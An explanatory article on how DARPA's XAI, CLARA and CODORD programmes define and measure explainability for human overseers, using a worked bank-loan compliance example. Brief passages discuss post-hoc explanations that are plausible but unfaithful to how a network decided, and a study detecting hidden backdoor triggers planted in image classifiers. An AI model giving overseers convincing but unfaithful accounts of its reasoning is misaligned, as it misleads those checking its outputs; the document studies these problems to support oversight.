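# Explainability requirements in government-funded AI research: what counts as a satisfactory explanation for a human overseer

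## What does a funder ask for when it asks for explainability?

Explainability is an AI system's capacity to account for its outputs in a way people can understand. Public agencies that fund AI research often ask for it, especially when a person must act on a system's outputs or answer for them afterwards. An intelligence analyst needs to know why an algorithm flagged an activity for investigation, and a bank compliance officer needs to know why an algorithm blocked a loan.

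Early AI systems mostly reasoned by logical inference over symbols that people could more or less read, and engineers could turn the trace of that inference into an explanation. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for proposals from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), those systems cost too much to build and were too brittle for the real world. Machine learning, in which software builds its own model from data, worked better, but its models were harder to explain.

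DARPA has addressed that problem in more than one way. In the XAI programme (2017–2021), it measured how explanations affected users. In CLARA, announced in February 2026, it wants proofs in a set style, and in AI Forge, a 2026 programme with the National Science Foundation, it wants causal claims that operators can test.

Part of the difference comes from who is reading and why. An overseer is anyone who must check, approve, correct or answer for what an AI system does. An operator uses the system during a task and must decide whether to act on its output. A subject-matter expert (SME) knows the field of application but not logic or machine learning. The reasons for explanation in the University of York's *Explainability* guidance include justifying a decision, for instance to a regulator, and correcting a system that makes errors in training. An explanation that satisfies an auditor may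 be of little use to an engineer who has to fix a fault.

### From a word to an obligation

An agency that wants to fund explainability has to specify what a team must deliver and how to tell whether the team has delivered it. It does this in a solicitation, a document describing the research it will pay for and how it will judge that research. DARPA calls the teams it funds "performers."

CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering) is a useful example because much of its paperwork is public. DARPA issued the call under an umbrella announcement, *Disruptioneering* (2025), which requires the agency to set out goals, metrics, deliverables and a payment schedule for each such project. Reviewers then judge proposals first on scientific and technical merit, which includes a detailed rationale for why the approach can meet the programme's goals and metrics. A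 team with a good idea about explanation will therefore struggle to win funding if the idea doesn't bear on any of the metrics.

DARPA's *CLARA* (2026), the programme's public page, states the goal of creating "high-assurance AI" by tightly integrating machine learning with automated reasoning, which is software that derives conclusions from stated premises by logical rules. The programme's notice, which Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks CLARA concepts* reprints, includes explainability in its definition of "assurance", which is "verifiability with strong explainability to humans", based on automated logical proofs and vetted building blocks of logic.

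The programme's metrics have a threshold for each phase. Grosof (2026), the programme's manager, presented them to prospective applicants in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, and warned that the solicitation prevails wherever his slides differ from it. Some thresholds rise over time. For example, a team must combine at least two kinds of technique in Phase 1 and at least three in Phase 2. Explainability has no threshold of its own. It is part of a metric called "verifiability without loss of performance", which requires a system to be fully verifiable and to make no more errors than the best existing system. For the explanation, Grosof specifies the form of the proof, which a system can get right without anyone having read the proof.

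Under the umbrella announcement, DARPA makes fixed payments when a performer completes agreed steps, and it may make Phase 2 depend on the outcome of Phase 1. CLARA offers up to $2m per award, over a 15-month first phase and an optional nine-month second phase. DARPA ties these payments to demonstrations, reports and attendance at programme events, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*. DARPA (2026) amended the call to move the anticipated start to 22 June 2026, which would put the end of Phase 1 in September 2027.

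Somebody other than the performer has to check the results, so DARPA pays a separate independent verification and validation (IV&V) team. How independent the check is depends on who picks the problems. According to DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the IV&V team tests each system on the field of application, datasets and points of comparison that the performer proposed, and adds its own scenarios in two hackathons. One applicant worried that teams would tune their systems to those scenarios, and DARPA replied that hackathon performance is only a portion of one of six metrics. This eases the worry about overfitting, but it also means that most of the scoring uses applications and datasets the performers chose.

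According to Grosof's slides, the IV&V team has a say in which existing system counts as the best one to beat, which gives it some influence over the comparison. The team may also start work before the performers do, on a reasoning system that the performers could then build on. If they did, the IV&V team would be testing something it had partly supplied. DARPA organized XAI differently. The government supplied the evaluator, and developers were to work on their own test problems for 18 months and then on common problems defined by the evaluator for 30 months.

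The exchange in the CLARA questions that matters most to an overseer is about whether teams should plan to test explanations on people. An applicant asked whether proofs would be enough to substantiate strong explainability, or whether teams should plan for submissions to an institutional review board, the ethics committee that approves research on human subjects. DARPA answered that it does not expect performers outside IV&V to need such submissions. The teams building the systems can apparently meet their targets without testing their explanations on any human readers. DARPA allowed the IV&V team to run such a study but did not promise one.

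### A loan over the limit

Suppose a system tells a bank's compliance officer that the bank may not make a proposed loan to an affiliate (roughly, a company under common control with the bank). The bank has $500m in capital and surplus, and it may lend no more than 10% of that to any one affiliate. It has already lent this affiliate $40m, and the proposed loan would add $15m.

- Limit for one affiliate: 10% × $500m = $50m
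- Total after the new loan: $40m + $15m = $55m
- $55m is more than $50m, so the bank may not make the loan.

The excess is $5m, and a new loan of up to $10m would have stayed within this limit.

The case is invented, but its rule is a simplified version of one in the Federal Reserve's Regulation W. The text in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, bars a bank from a "covered transaction" with an affiliate if the aggregate would exceed 10% of the bank's capital stock and surplus. Loans are covered transactions, according to the Federal Reserve's overview of the underlying statute. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines the aggregate as the new transaction plus everything outstanding, so the $15m should be added to the $40m rather than tested alone. The purpose, according to the Federal Register's *Transactions Between Member Banks and Their Affiliates* (2002),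 is to limit the risk that a bank takes on from its affiliates and how far it can pass on to them the subsidy it receives from the federal government.

The simplified rule leaves out a second limit of 20% for all affiliates together, which here would be $100m. Going by the Federal Reserve's *Frequently Asked Questions about Regulation W*, a real compliance officer would also have to consider collateral requirements, exemptions for some loans backed by cash or government securities, and an attribution rule that can treat a loan to an outsider as a loan to an affiliate if the affiliate ends up with the money. The $500m also has to be calculated, because capital stock and surplus is a sum of several regulatory measures of the bank's capital.

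The setting is close to what DARPA has in mind. Grosof illustrates explainable reasoning with a 2015 pilot on compliance with this same regulation, and he uses a compliance officer as his example of a reader who is not an expert in logic.

### Explainability and its neighbours

With the loan in hand, it is easier to separate four terms that people in this field often run together.

Explainability depends on the reader, so the loan system is explainable if the officer can understand the explanation she gets. Grosof's standard is somewhat higher, in that the readers should ideally be subject matter experts and strong explainability includes "fine grained editability", which lets people change the system's knowledge piece by piece as well as read it.

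Interpretability is the study of how a model's behaviour arises, often by examining its internal workings. Suppose a neural network, a model that learns numerical weights from examples, handles the loan. A researcher who finds which parts of the network represent the figure for existing lending has learned something about the network, but this may not help the officer.

DARPA uses "verifiability" to mean automatically proving that an output is correct. Software derives "not allowed" from the rule and the bank's figures, and a program can check every step. The proof doesn't establish that the figures themselves are right, so if someone has entered $40m when the true figure is $30m, the software will produce a valid proof of the wrong answer.

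Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the process that produced the output. It is easy to mistake for plausibility, the degree to which an explanation convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Confusion is most likely with post-hoc explanations, which a separate step or method produces after the output exists.

The word "verifiable" has two meanings in this debate. DARPA uses it for an output that software can prove correct. Others use it for an explanation that someone can check against the computation behind the output, which is a question about faithfulness. A system made only of if-then rules and facts (a logic program) can be verifiable in both senses, because the derivation of the answer can also be the explanation. If a neural network makes the decision and a second program then proves that the decision was right, the system is verifiable in DARPA's sense,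 but the proof is no evidence of how the network decided.

### Four tests

An explanation may have to pass four tests: the reader must understand it (comprehension), its reasons must be enough to establish the conclusion (support), it must match how the system produced the output (faithfulness), and it must help the reader decide well (usefulness). Passing one test does not guarantee passing another.

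An explanation can be true and easy to understand without supporting its conclusion. For example, the officer might read that a new loan is unlawful because "the bank has already lent this affiliate $40m and is close to its $50m limit." This doesn't establish that the loan is unlawful, because it omits the loan's size, and a further loan of $5m would be lawful. Software is good at catching such gaps, provided somebody has first written the rule and the figures in a formal language.

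An explanation can also have support without faithfulness. Suppose the network learned from the bank's past refusals and rejected this loan mainly because of the affiliate's line of business. A separate program then looks up the figures and prints the sum: $40m plus $15m is $55m, which is over $50m. This argument is clear and valid, and here it leads the officer to the right decision, but it is not why the network rejected the loan. If the next request is for $8m, the total will be a lawful $48m, yet the network may well reject that loan too, and an officer who believed the sum was the network's reasoning will not expect it. DARPA's 2016 call for XAI invited something similar. It listed, among techniques worth pursuing, ones that would use story generation and other means to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. An investigator needs access to the network's workings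 to expose the mismatch, or at least the ability to vary the inputs and observe the results.

A faithful explanation also fails if the officer cannot understand it. A printout of every number the network computed in reaching the refusal would match the process exactly, but it would run to many pages and she could do nothing with it. A long formal proof fails for the same reason if she cannot read the notation.

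An explanation can be readable, valid and faithful but still not useful. Suppose a rule-based system calculates the total itself, so its explanation has all three properties, but the affiliate repaid $10m that morning and the bank has not yet updated its records. The true total after the new loan is $45m, so the bank is allowed to lend, but the system refuses the loan. An officer who saw only the refusal might phone the lending desk to check the balance, but she might simply sign if she also saw a tidy derivation. Whether real officers behave this way is an empirical question. Answering it requires comparing the decisions people make with and without the explanation, not just inspecting the explanation.

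## How did DARPA's XAI programme measure a good explanation?

DARPA built a comparison of that kind into the XAI programme. The goal was for people to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, so success depended on the explanation's effect on users. Gunning and Aha (2019) wrote in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that measuring a model's explainability automatically would be convenient, but only experiments with people can show whether an explanation works. David Gunning managed the programme, and David Aha worked at the Naval Research Laboratory, which evaluated it.

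### Teams and test problems

DARPA's 2016 briefing for applicants named two technical areas: explainable models and the interfaces that present their explanations, and the psychology of explanation. It listed the evaluator separately, whereas XAITK, the website for the programme's software toolkit, lists evaluation as a third technical area. Eleven teams built systems, and a twelfth, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), worked on the psychology. DARPA expected to spend roughly $0.8m to $2m a year on each development team, while CLARA caps a whole award at $2m.

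DARPA suggested three ways to make a system explainable. In "deep explanation", a team modifies a neural network so that it learns features people can recognise, or adds a component that generates explanations. A team can also train an "interpretable model" with a structure people can read, such as a list of rules. In "model induction", the team treats an existing model as a black box and uses its inputs and outputs to fit a simpler model that approximates its behaviour.

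Each development team worked on one or both of two challenge problems. In the data analytics problem, a system searches a large collection of video, images and text, flags items of interest, such as two trucks being loaded, and explains why it flagged them. An analyst then decides which items to report or pursue. In the autonomy problem, a system learns to carry out missions, for example with a simulated drone, and explains its behaviour in a review afterwards. An operator then decides which tasks to give it in future. The analyst may need only the reason for one recommendation, but the operator needs to know how the drone will behave in new conditions.

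The first test problems did not closely resemble military work. Gunning and Aha list pedestrian detection, Atari games, the strategy game StarCraft II and answering questions about images. DARPA planned to test the systems with "surrogate users", people standing in for analysts and operators, although a team at the Palo Alto Research Center intended to recruit drone operators and analysts.

### The five measures

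In 2016, DARPA named five measures of an explanation's effectiveness but left the evaluator and the teams to work out much of the scoring.

**User satisfaction** is the user's own rating of how clear and useful an explanation is. IHMC's psychologists developed a questionnaire to measure it. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system, and its questionnaire items cover, for instance, whether the explanation seems complete and has enough detail.

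Hoffman and colleagues checked the questionnaire in two ways. First, 35 people at a DARPA-sponsored meeting of XAI researchers judged whether each item was essential, useful or unnecessary. On a scale from −1 to +1, average agreement was 0.60 among computer scientists but 0.43 among participants with doctorates, which is below the critical value of 0.50 they cite. They still called the agreement reasonably high. Then eight students and junior researchers at IHMC used the questionnaire to rate good and bad explanations of cruise control, hurricane prediction and phone navigation. Experts wrote the good explanations, and Hoffman's team wrote the bad ones, which were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors.

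The good explanations scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30.00. The difference missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.08). The test statistic in the paper, 0.455, is too small to give that p-value, but 4.55 would give it, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. Even with that correction, the result is weak evidence that the questionnaire can separate two competent explanations, because it comes from only eight people telling a good explanation from a deliberately bad one.

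A user's **mental model** is their understanding of the AI system. DARPA wanted to know whether users understood individual decisions and the system as a whole, could assess its strengths and weaknesses, and could predict what it would do and how to intervene. The simplest way to score this is a prediction task, in which the user says what the system will do in new cases and gets a point for each correct answer. Hoffman and colleagues advise also asking for a confidence rating and a written justification.

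An evaluator can also score the content of what users say. Hoffman and colleagues break an expert's account of cruise control into ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions, and count how many appear in the user's account. A user who mentions six concepts and three propositions would score 60% for concepts and 50% for propositions. This method works for cruise control because the expert understands the system. It is much harder to apply to a neural network that nobody fully understands, since the user's score is only as good as the expert's account.

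**Task performance** is how well people do the job with the explanation. Gunning and Aha describe four experimental conditions:

- the new system with its explanations
- the same system with the explanations switched off
- the same system with partial explanations
- an existing state-of-the-art system that cannot explain itself.

To see why the last condition matters, suppose analysts judge 70% of video clips correctly with the existing system, 66% with the new system when its explanations are off, and 74% when they are on. (These figures are invented.) The explanations raise accuracy by eight percentage points, but replacing the existing system raises it by only four, because analysts do worse with the new system than with the existing one when explanations are off. A team that didn't test the existing system would report the eight-point gain and miss the four-point loss from changing models.

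**Trust assessment** measures whether users know when to trust the system, so the score has to depend on whether the system was right. Suppose a system is right about 80 clips out of 100. An analyst who accepts all 100 recommendations misses all 20 errors. A second analyst accepts 75 of the correct recommendations and rejects 15 of the wrong ones, so she makes 90 good decisions. She trusts the system less but more appropriately, yet the first analyst would score higher on a survey that asked how much they trust the system.

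**Correctability** covers finding the system's errors, correcting them and continuing to train it. DARPA labelled it "extra credit". Gunning and Aha kept it in their overview of the framework but left it out of the measurement categories for the first phase, which instead include "explanation goodness", a check of an explanation's features against preset criteria. Making correctability optional is odd, since many overseers are there to correct the system. CLARA gives correction more prominence, at least on paper, by including "fine grained editability" in its definition of strong explainability.

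### The psychology behind the measures

IHMC's model of explanation connects most of these measures in a causal chain. The user receives an explanation and revises her mental model of the system. A better mental model lets her perform better, and her initial trust or mistrust becomes appropriate trust, which leads to appropriate use. Evaluators can measure points in this chain by rating the explanation, testing the user's understanding and scoring her performance.

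If the chain holds, evaluators can measure performance and infer that the user has understood. Hoffman and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis and cite earlier research that gives reason for caution. Berry and Broadbent found in 1984 that operators of a simulated industrial process could perform well with a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. In other research, people who drew adequate diagrams of a system were no better at predicting its behaviour. Hoffman and colleagues therefore recommend more than one test of a user's mental model. They also warn that an explanation can reinforce a flawed mental model, for example by overwhelming people with detail or leaving them no way to ask questions.

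DARPA did not plan an independent test of this theory. It told applicants in 2016 that the government evaluator would not assess the psychological models, and asked the psychology team to say how it would validate its own model against the other teams' results.

The work continued after the programme with *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023), which presents scales in enough detail for other researchers to use. For mental models and for the joint performance of people and AI, however, the paper offers a choice of methods with different strengths and weaknesses. Two evaluators could both report that users understood a system when one meant that users predicted its outputs and the other that they described it in roughly the terms an expert would use.

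### What the user studies found

In his retrospective presentation *Explainable AI (XAI)*, DARPA's Matt Turek counts 12,700 participants in the programme's user studies. Researchers guided 1,900 of them through the experiment, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 (85%) worked alone and unmonitored, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Turek cites a May 2019 report on the first-phase evaluations, so the total may not include later studies.

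This was a lot of testing for a field in which developers often skip it. Ashley Suh, a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, has since expressed concern that people do not validate "explainable" systems with the humans who are supposed to understand them.

Turek's first finding is that users prefer systems that explain their decisions over systems that only give decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was difficult enough, and the mental effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. They were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and especially valuable in unusual cases. This is good news for oversight, because an overseer adds most when the system makes a mistake. But Turek gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to say how many more mistakes an overseer would catch. He also notes that the measures can change over time, so results from one session may not hold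 for someone who uses a system every day.

Rutgers University and GE Healthcare worked on a system that looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in medical images. It explained each classification with example images that an algorithm had selected to teach the user how the system decides. In a study, radiologists predicted the system's answer more effectively than they predicted whether the patient had the condition. This suggests that they had a good mental model of the system, but it doesn't show that they diagnosed patients better. Turek reports neither the number of radiologists nor a comparison with radiologists who saw no examples.

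Earlier Rutgers experiments came closer to isolating the effect of the explanation. Gunning and Aha report that explanations made people's reasoning about a model more accurate when the images were unfamiliar. With familiar kinds of image, explanations helped people judge when to trust the model's predictions.

A Carnegie Mellon team studied "poisoned" image classifiers, in which an attacker has planted a hidden trigger that causes wrong answers. Its tool let a person generate altered images, look for possible triggers in them, and test whether those triggers fooled the classifier. As of September 2020, a person with the tool outperformed automated detection systems working alone. The comparison is useful for deciding whether to keep a human in the process, but it cannot separate the tool's contribution from the person's. That would require also testing people without the tool.

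Berkeley researchers let users advise a self-driving system through written rules. Turek says this improved safety and raised users' trust significantly more than explanations alone did. The safety result matters more here, since higher trust is an improvement only if users had trusted the system too little.

### Does explainability cost accuracy?

DARPA's case for the programme included a chart with explainability on one axis and predictive performance on the other. DARPA placed deep learning at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, at the explainable but less accurate end. If the chart is right, an agency that insists on explainability has to accept more errors or pay for research that reduces the trade-off. DARPA marked the chart "notional", meaning that it illustrated an idea rather than plotting measurements.

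In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objected to the chart. She pointed out that it wasn't based on data and that it was unclear which algorithms would produce it. She argued that it is a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off, and that a smooth trade-off is unusual when the data consist of meaningful features. She also thought the myth was harmful because it had led many researchers not to try building interpretable models.

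DARPA can answer this criticism in part. The chart was already labelled "notional" in 2016, so the agency was not presenting it as data. Gunning and Aha wrote only that there "seems to be" a tension and that the best-performing methods are "often" the least explainable. Interpretable models were also one of the three approaches DARPA funded. But none of this shows that the trade-off is real, and the chart was still marked "notional" when Turek used it in his retrospective on the programme.

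Rudin and her colleagues later offered evidence in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which says that most algorithms predict about equally well on data in tables and that interpretable models can solve even the most difficult computer vision benchmarks. But Rudin claims only that a trade-off is not inevitable, and she accepted in 2018 that some high-stakes applications might require a black box. The two sides are therefore closer than the word "myth" suggests, and they differ mostly on where to start. Rudin would have a team try an interpretable model first, while a team that took the chart at face value might never find out whether one was good enough.

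The programme produced one result that counts against the chart. Berkeley's "Guided Zoom" compares the parts of an image that a classifier relied on with the evidence it relied on in training, and uses the comparison to correct the initial prediction. Turek gives these accuracy figures:

| Images | Conventional network | With Guided Zoom |
|---|---:|---:|
| Birds | 82.3% | 85.0% |
| Dogs | 86.9% | 88.3% |
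| Aircraft | 87.5% | 88.9% |

On the bird images, this removed about 15% of the errors, so a technique originally developed for explanation made the classifier more accurate. The result does not fully test Rudin's position, because the underlying model was still a conventional neural network and the table contains no interpretable model. It also does not show whether people understood the explanations. The classifiers date from the late 2010s, so the size of the gain is now of historical interest.

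### What users' scores could not show

An explanation can satisfy a person and improve their work even if it doesn't describe how the system reached its answer. In its November 2017 update, DARPA illustrated deep explanation with a system that identifies a bird as a downy woodpecker and adds a sentence citing its black and white colouring and the red patch on its head. If the network had actually relied on the tree bark in the background, the sentence would still be clear and true of the bird, and it might even help a novice get better at recognising woodpeckers. Scores for satisfaction and task performance would then both go up, but neither would reveal that the sentence gave the wrong reasons for the network's answer.

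Some of the methods that DARPA considered could produce explanations that did not reflect how the system had reached its output. Gunning and Aha describe training a second network to generate explanations without explicitly identifying the features that the original network had used. Such a network could learn to write what people say about woodpeckers, whether or not the original network had used those features. Other teams examined the model more directly. Charles River Analytics, for instance, systematically added and removed concepts and measured the effect on the system's output. But a user's satisfaction rating would not distinguish between the two methods if their explanations were equally convincing.

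Prediction tasks are the best of the five measures for this purpose if the evaluator picks the right cases. The compliance officer who mistook a correct sum for the network's reasoning would correctly predict a refusal every time on a test containing only loans over the limit. A lawful request that the network also refused, such as the one for $8m, would expose her mistake. But the evaluator would know to include such a case only if they already suspected that the network was using something other than the sum.

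The psychologists considered this issue. In a presentation on the measures, Hoffman (2019) listed "veridicality or fidelity" among the criteria for a good explanation, separately from users' satisfaction. But even an expert judge cannot tell from reading the woodpecker sentence whether it is faithful. Someone has to test the network itself, for instance by changing the background and leaving the bird alone.

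## What does DARPA's proof requirement demand?

CLARA requires a proof of each output, with a structure that DARPA specifies, whereas the XAI programme measured an explanation's effect on users. Software can check much of that structure without human readers, so it is cheaper to test than a user's understanding and easier to write into a contract. It is less clear how well checking a proof's structure can substitute for testing whether users understand it.

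In his slides for applicants, Grosof says the proofs must be automatic, meaning that software finds them. They must also provide "logical explainability" that is hierarchical, fine-grained and in natural-deduction style, with a "low (≤ 10) unfolding expansion". A hierarchical proof starts with a few main steps, and the reader can open each one into smaller steps. If the proof is also fine-grained, she can keep going until she reaches single rules and facts. In natural deduction, each line follows from earlier lines by a small, familiar rule of inference. The "unfolding expansion" requirement seems to limit how much the proof grows as she opens it, but Grosof doesn't define the term.

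Ten is the only number in the metrics that concerns the explanation itself. The conditions that go with it are about how well the system works:

| Condition | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Full | Full |
| Error rate | No higher than the best existing system's | Same |
| Reliability on the combined task | Higher than a conventionally built system's | Same |
| Compute time | Polynomial for drawing conclusions | Polynomial for training as well |
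| Training data for a new task | No threshold | Less than the best existing system needs |

### Where this style of proof comes from

In the early twentieth century, logicians usually wrote formal proofs using a few axioms and only one or two rules of inference. These systems were convenient to study but looked nothing like ordinary argument. Proving "if A, then A" takes five lines in a standard one. The German logician Gerhard Gentzen wanted a system closer to how mathematicians reason, and published natural deduction in 1934–35. To prove "if A, then B" in his system, you assume A, derive B and then drop the assumption. If you have both "if A, then B" and A, you may conclude B.

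Much proof software works differently. In resolution, a method from 1965, the software rewrites every statement in the same format, assumes the opposite of the statement to be proved, and searches for a contradiction. This suits computers but produces proofs that are hard for people to read. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a related kind of solver to settle a problem about Pythagorean triples. Their proof took up about 200 terabytes, so no human could read it, though software could check every line. DARPA's style requirement prevents a team from giving a compliance officer a proof like that, although the team could presumably use such a solver internally and translate the result.

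The idea of letting users inspect a program's reasoning goes back to the expert systems of the 1970s, which applied rules collected from specialists. MYCIN, developed at Stanford, used several hundred if-then rules to recommend antibiotics. When the program asked for information, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was testing. The doctor could also type HOW to see the rules behind a conclusion. By repeating these commands, the doctor could move up and down the chain of rules.

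MYCIN also showed a limit of such explanations. One of its rules was not to give tetracycline to children under eight. William Clancey, who built a teaching program on top of MYCIN, pointed out that the rule didn't include the reason, that the drug can discolour growing teeth. A doctor who knew only the rule couldn't judge when to make an exception. CLARA's proofs would have the same limit. An officer could see that a loan breaks the 10% rule, but not why the rule exists, unless somebody had added the reason.

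In *How to Write a Proof* (1995), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport recommended writing proofs as a hierarchy of numbered steps, each with its own lower-level proof. He recalled finding an error in a textbook proof of the Schröder–Bernstein theorem, a basic result about the sizes of infinite sets, while expanding the proof for a class. About twenty years later, he reread the proof and could not find the error. He found it again within minutes of starting to rewrite the proof in structured form. The story is good evidence that structure helps the person writing a proof, but in CLARA the overseer only reads proofs that the software has written.

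### CODORD and its tools

CLARA's closest precursor is CODORD, a 2024 DARPA programme that Grosof also manages. It concerns rules about what people must, may and must not do, and aims to translate such rules from English into logic automatically. DARPA's solicitation, *Human-AI Communication for Deontic Reasoning Devops (CODORD)*, required each team to choose an open-source logical language that met four criteria. One was "strong explainability", which included "fully detailed proof-type explanations (for all answers)" that people without training in logic would find very easy to understand.

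This standard is demanding, but DARPA treated it as one that existing tools could already meet, citing a 2013 paper on debugging rule sets and a 2010 paper on a graphical interface. CODORD's metrics measure whether the system gives correct answers, how much of the logic it generates automatically, and how much human labour it takes, but not whether anyone understood an explanation.

CODORD does test how well people can use its tools. A separate test team writes rules both with each performer's software and by hand, so that DARPA can compare the two methods. The tests are also meant to assess how accessible the software is to people ranging from novices to experienced logicians. A similar test of explanations could give novices a proof and ask them whether changing one of the facts would change the conclusion.

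Rulelog is one of the languages DARPA said a team could use, with ErgoAI as an open-source toolset. It extends Prolog, a well-known logic programming language. Its most important feature for explanation is that its rules can be defeasible, meaning they can have exceptions. Grosof (2024), in *Human-AI Communication for Deontic Reasoning Devops (CODORD)*, gives the general form of such rules as "H if P, unless there's a stronger counterargument."

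ErgoAI also links the two programmes. DARPA (2026) told CLARA applicants that CODORD uses ErgoAI and that the CLARA solicitation cites it, though neither programme depends on the other's success. Grosof co-wrote much of the research on these tools that the documents cite. He knows better than most what the tools can do, but the confidence that non-logicians can follow their proofs comes largely from people who helped develop the tools.

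### The loan as a proof

The proof for the loan over the limit is short. Under the bank's rule, if a loan would take the total above the limit and no exemption applies, the bank may not make it.

1. After the loan, the affiliate would owe the bank $55m.
2. The limit for one affiliate is $50m.
3. $55m is more than $50m.
4. No exemption applies.
5. So the bank may not make the loan.

Line 5 follows from the rule and lines 1 to 4 by the inference that Gentzen's system allows from "if A, then B" and A. An officer who doubts the total can open line 1:

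- 1.1. The affiliate already owes $40m (loan records).
- 1.2. The proposed loan is $15m (application).
- 1.3. The total includes both existing and new loans (Regulation W).
- 1.4. $40m + $15m = $55m (arithmetic).

Software can check the arithmetic and the final inference, but not the loan records or the translation of Regulation W into logic, so the officer's time is best spent on lines 1.1 to 1.3. A list of the facts and rules the proof relies on might help her more than the whole proof.

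Line 4 is the trickiest. Suppose the system's rules include two exemptions, one for loans fully backed by cash and one for loans fully backed by US government securities. The system splits line 4 into two findings, that the records show no cash backing and that they show no securities. If the affiliate then pledges government securities that cover the full $15m, the second finding is false, line 4 fails, and the system has to withdraw line 5.

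With defeasible rules, one new fact can overturn a conclusion even if none of the earlier facts was wrong. An officer who has signed off on a proof may therefore need a new one when new facts come in. This could not happen in classical logic, where a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added.

If the system loses its proof that the loan is forbidden, it still hasn't proved that the loan is permitted. To prove that, it needs another rule, such as "a bank may make any loan that no rule forbids". Somebody has to decide whether to include such a rule, and that choice matters a great deal in a weapons system.

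An author can also write an exemption as a separate rule that takes priority over the general one. According to DARPA, defeasibility lets authors express rules and their exceptions clearly and modularly. They can add an exemption without rewriting the original rule. But a reader who looks only at the original rule will miss the exemption, so a good explanation also has to include the arguments the system considered and rejected.

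### Sound, complete and approximate proofs

Grosof writes "sound, complete, approximation" in brackets next to "automatic proofs". A proof method is sound if everything it proves follows from the premises, and complete if it can prove everything that follows. Grosof doesn't explain "approximation", which presumably covers methods that give only bounds or estimates. Teams must also supply "guarantees for verifiability" with their theory, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*.

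An unsound system could give the officer a proof that the $55m total is within the limit. An incomplete system might fail to prove something true, and when a rule has exceptions, that failure can produce a wrong answer. Line 4 of the loan proof is the claim that no exemption applies, which the system may have concluded only because it searched for an exemption and found none. If the search ended before reaching an exemption that applies, the system will forbid a lawful loan and give the officer a proof that appears valid.

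Rulelog has a partial remedy called restraint, which assigns the value "undefined" to questions that the software has set aside to save computing time. If the system marked the exemption as undefined, the conclusion about the loan should be undefined too. The officer would then know to look into it herself.

One applicant asked how CLARA's assurance would work with probabilities, since machine learning systems mostly output numbers rather than yes or no. Using one of Grosof's examples, a targeting system that must not strike too close to a school bus, the applicant asked how likely it would have to be that terrorists were using a school before such a strike was allowed. DARPA replied that it wants systems to infer probabilities together with information about them, such as upper and lower bounds.

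A system could prove that a probability lies between 2% and 5%, and an overseer could check how it reached that range. But the proof can't establish what level of risk is acceptable. A person has to set that threshold, and the explanation should make clear who set it and at what level.

### At most ten of what?

"Unfolding expansion" most naturally means that a line may open into at most ten smaller lines. A proof with ten main lines and three levels could then hold 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 basic steps, but a reader who follows one branch to the bottom would see at most 30 lines, ten at each level. With six levels, the proof could hold a million basic steps, and the reader would see at most 60 lines. This hierarchy is useful because an officer who wants to know about one exemption doesn't have to read the rest of the proof.

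A cap on each line makes a proof easier to navigate but no shorter, so checking the entire proof still means checking all 1,000 basic steps. If one of them relies on a wrong fact, an officer who follows a single branch at random sees ten basic steps and has a 1% chance of finding the mistake. Her chance would be higher if she knew where mistakes tend to occur, or if a main line immediately looked wrong to her.

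The phrase could also refer to total length. In logic programming, "unfolding" a rule means replacing a reference to it with its contents, which usually makes the text longer. On this reading, a 20-line proof could grow to at most 200 lines when fully unfolded, and an overseer might realistically read all of it. A third possibility is a limit of ten levels, although "expansion" fits that less well.

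The first reading seems most likely because the phrase appears alongside "hierarchical" and "fine-grain", but the slides alone can't settle it. Slides and solicitations can differ on this sort of number, as they did for CODORD. In his CODORD slides, Grosof allowed teams to use up to four times as much labour as the existing method in Phase 1 and twice as much in Phase 2. In the solicitation, which takes precedence, DARPA allowed twice as much in Phase 1 and no more than the existing method in Phase 2. DARPA didn't change the CLARA call's metrics in either of its two amendments. In the first, it mostly moved dates and updated the eligibility rules, and in the second, DARPA (2026) completed the list of attachments.

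Whatever the number means, a badly organised proof could satisfy it. Suppose a loan has a hypothetical 25 possible exemptions. With a cap of ten, they can't all go under one line. A system could sensibly group them by kind, such as those based on collateral and those based on the borrower. It could also put the first ten under "exemptions, part 1" and carry on from there. Both proofs would meet the cap, but only the first would help the officer find the exemption she has in mind. Software can count the lines under a heading much more easily than it can judge whether the heading means anything to a banker.

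### Accuracy and computing time

CLARA doesn't let a team trade accuracy for explainability, a condition that would be very hard to meet if DARPA's XAI chart were right. A CLARA system must match the best existing system's error rate and be more reliable on the combined task, including on edge cases, than a conventionally built one. Grosof expects to measure reliability by something like the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a system scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect system 1.

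This protects overseers from a system that gives good explanations but is often wrong. But the comparison uses average performance, so a new system could match the existing one while making different mistakes. The same error rate could do more harm if the existing system fails mostly on unusual loans, which officers already know to check, and the new one fails on routine loans.

The condition on computing time limits how fast that time may grow as the system's knowledge grows. With polynomial growth, the time might rise with the square of the number of rules, so doubling the rules quadruples the time. Exponential growth is far worse, because each additional rule might double the time.

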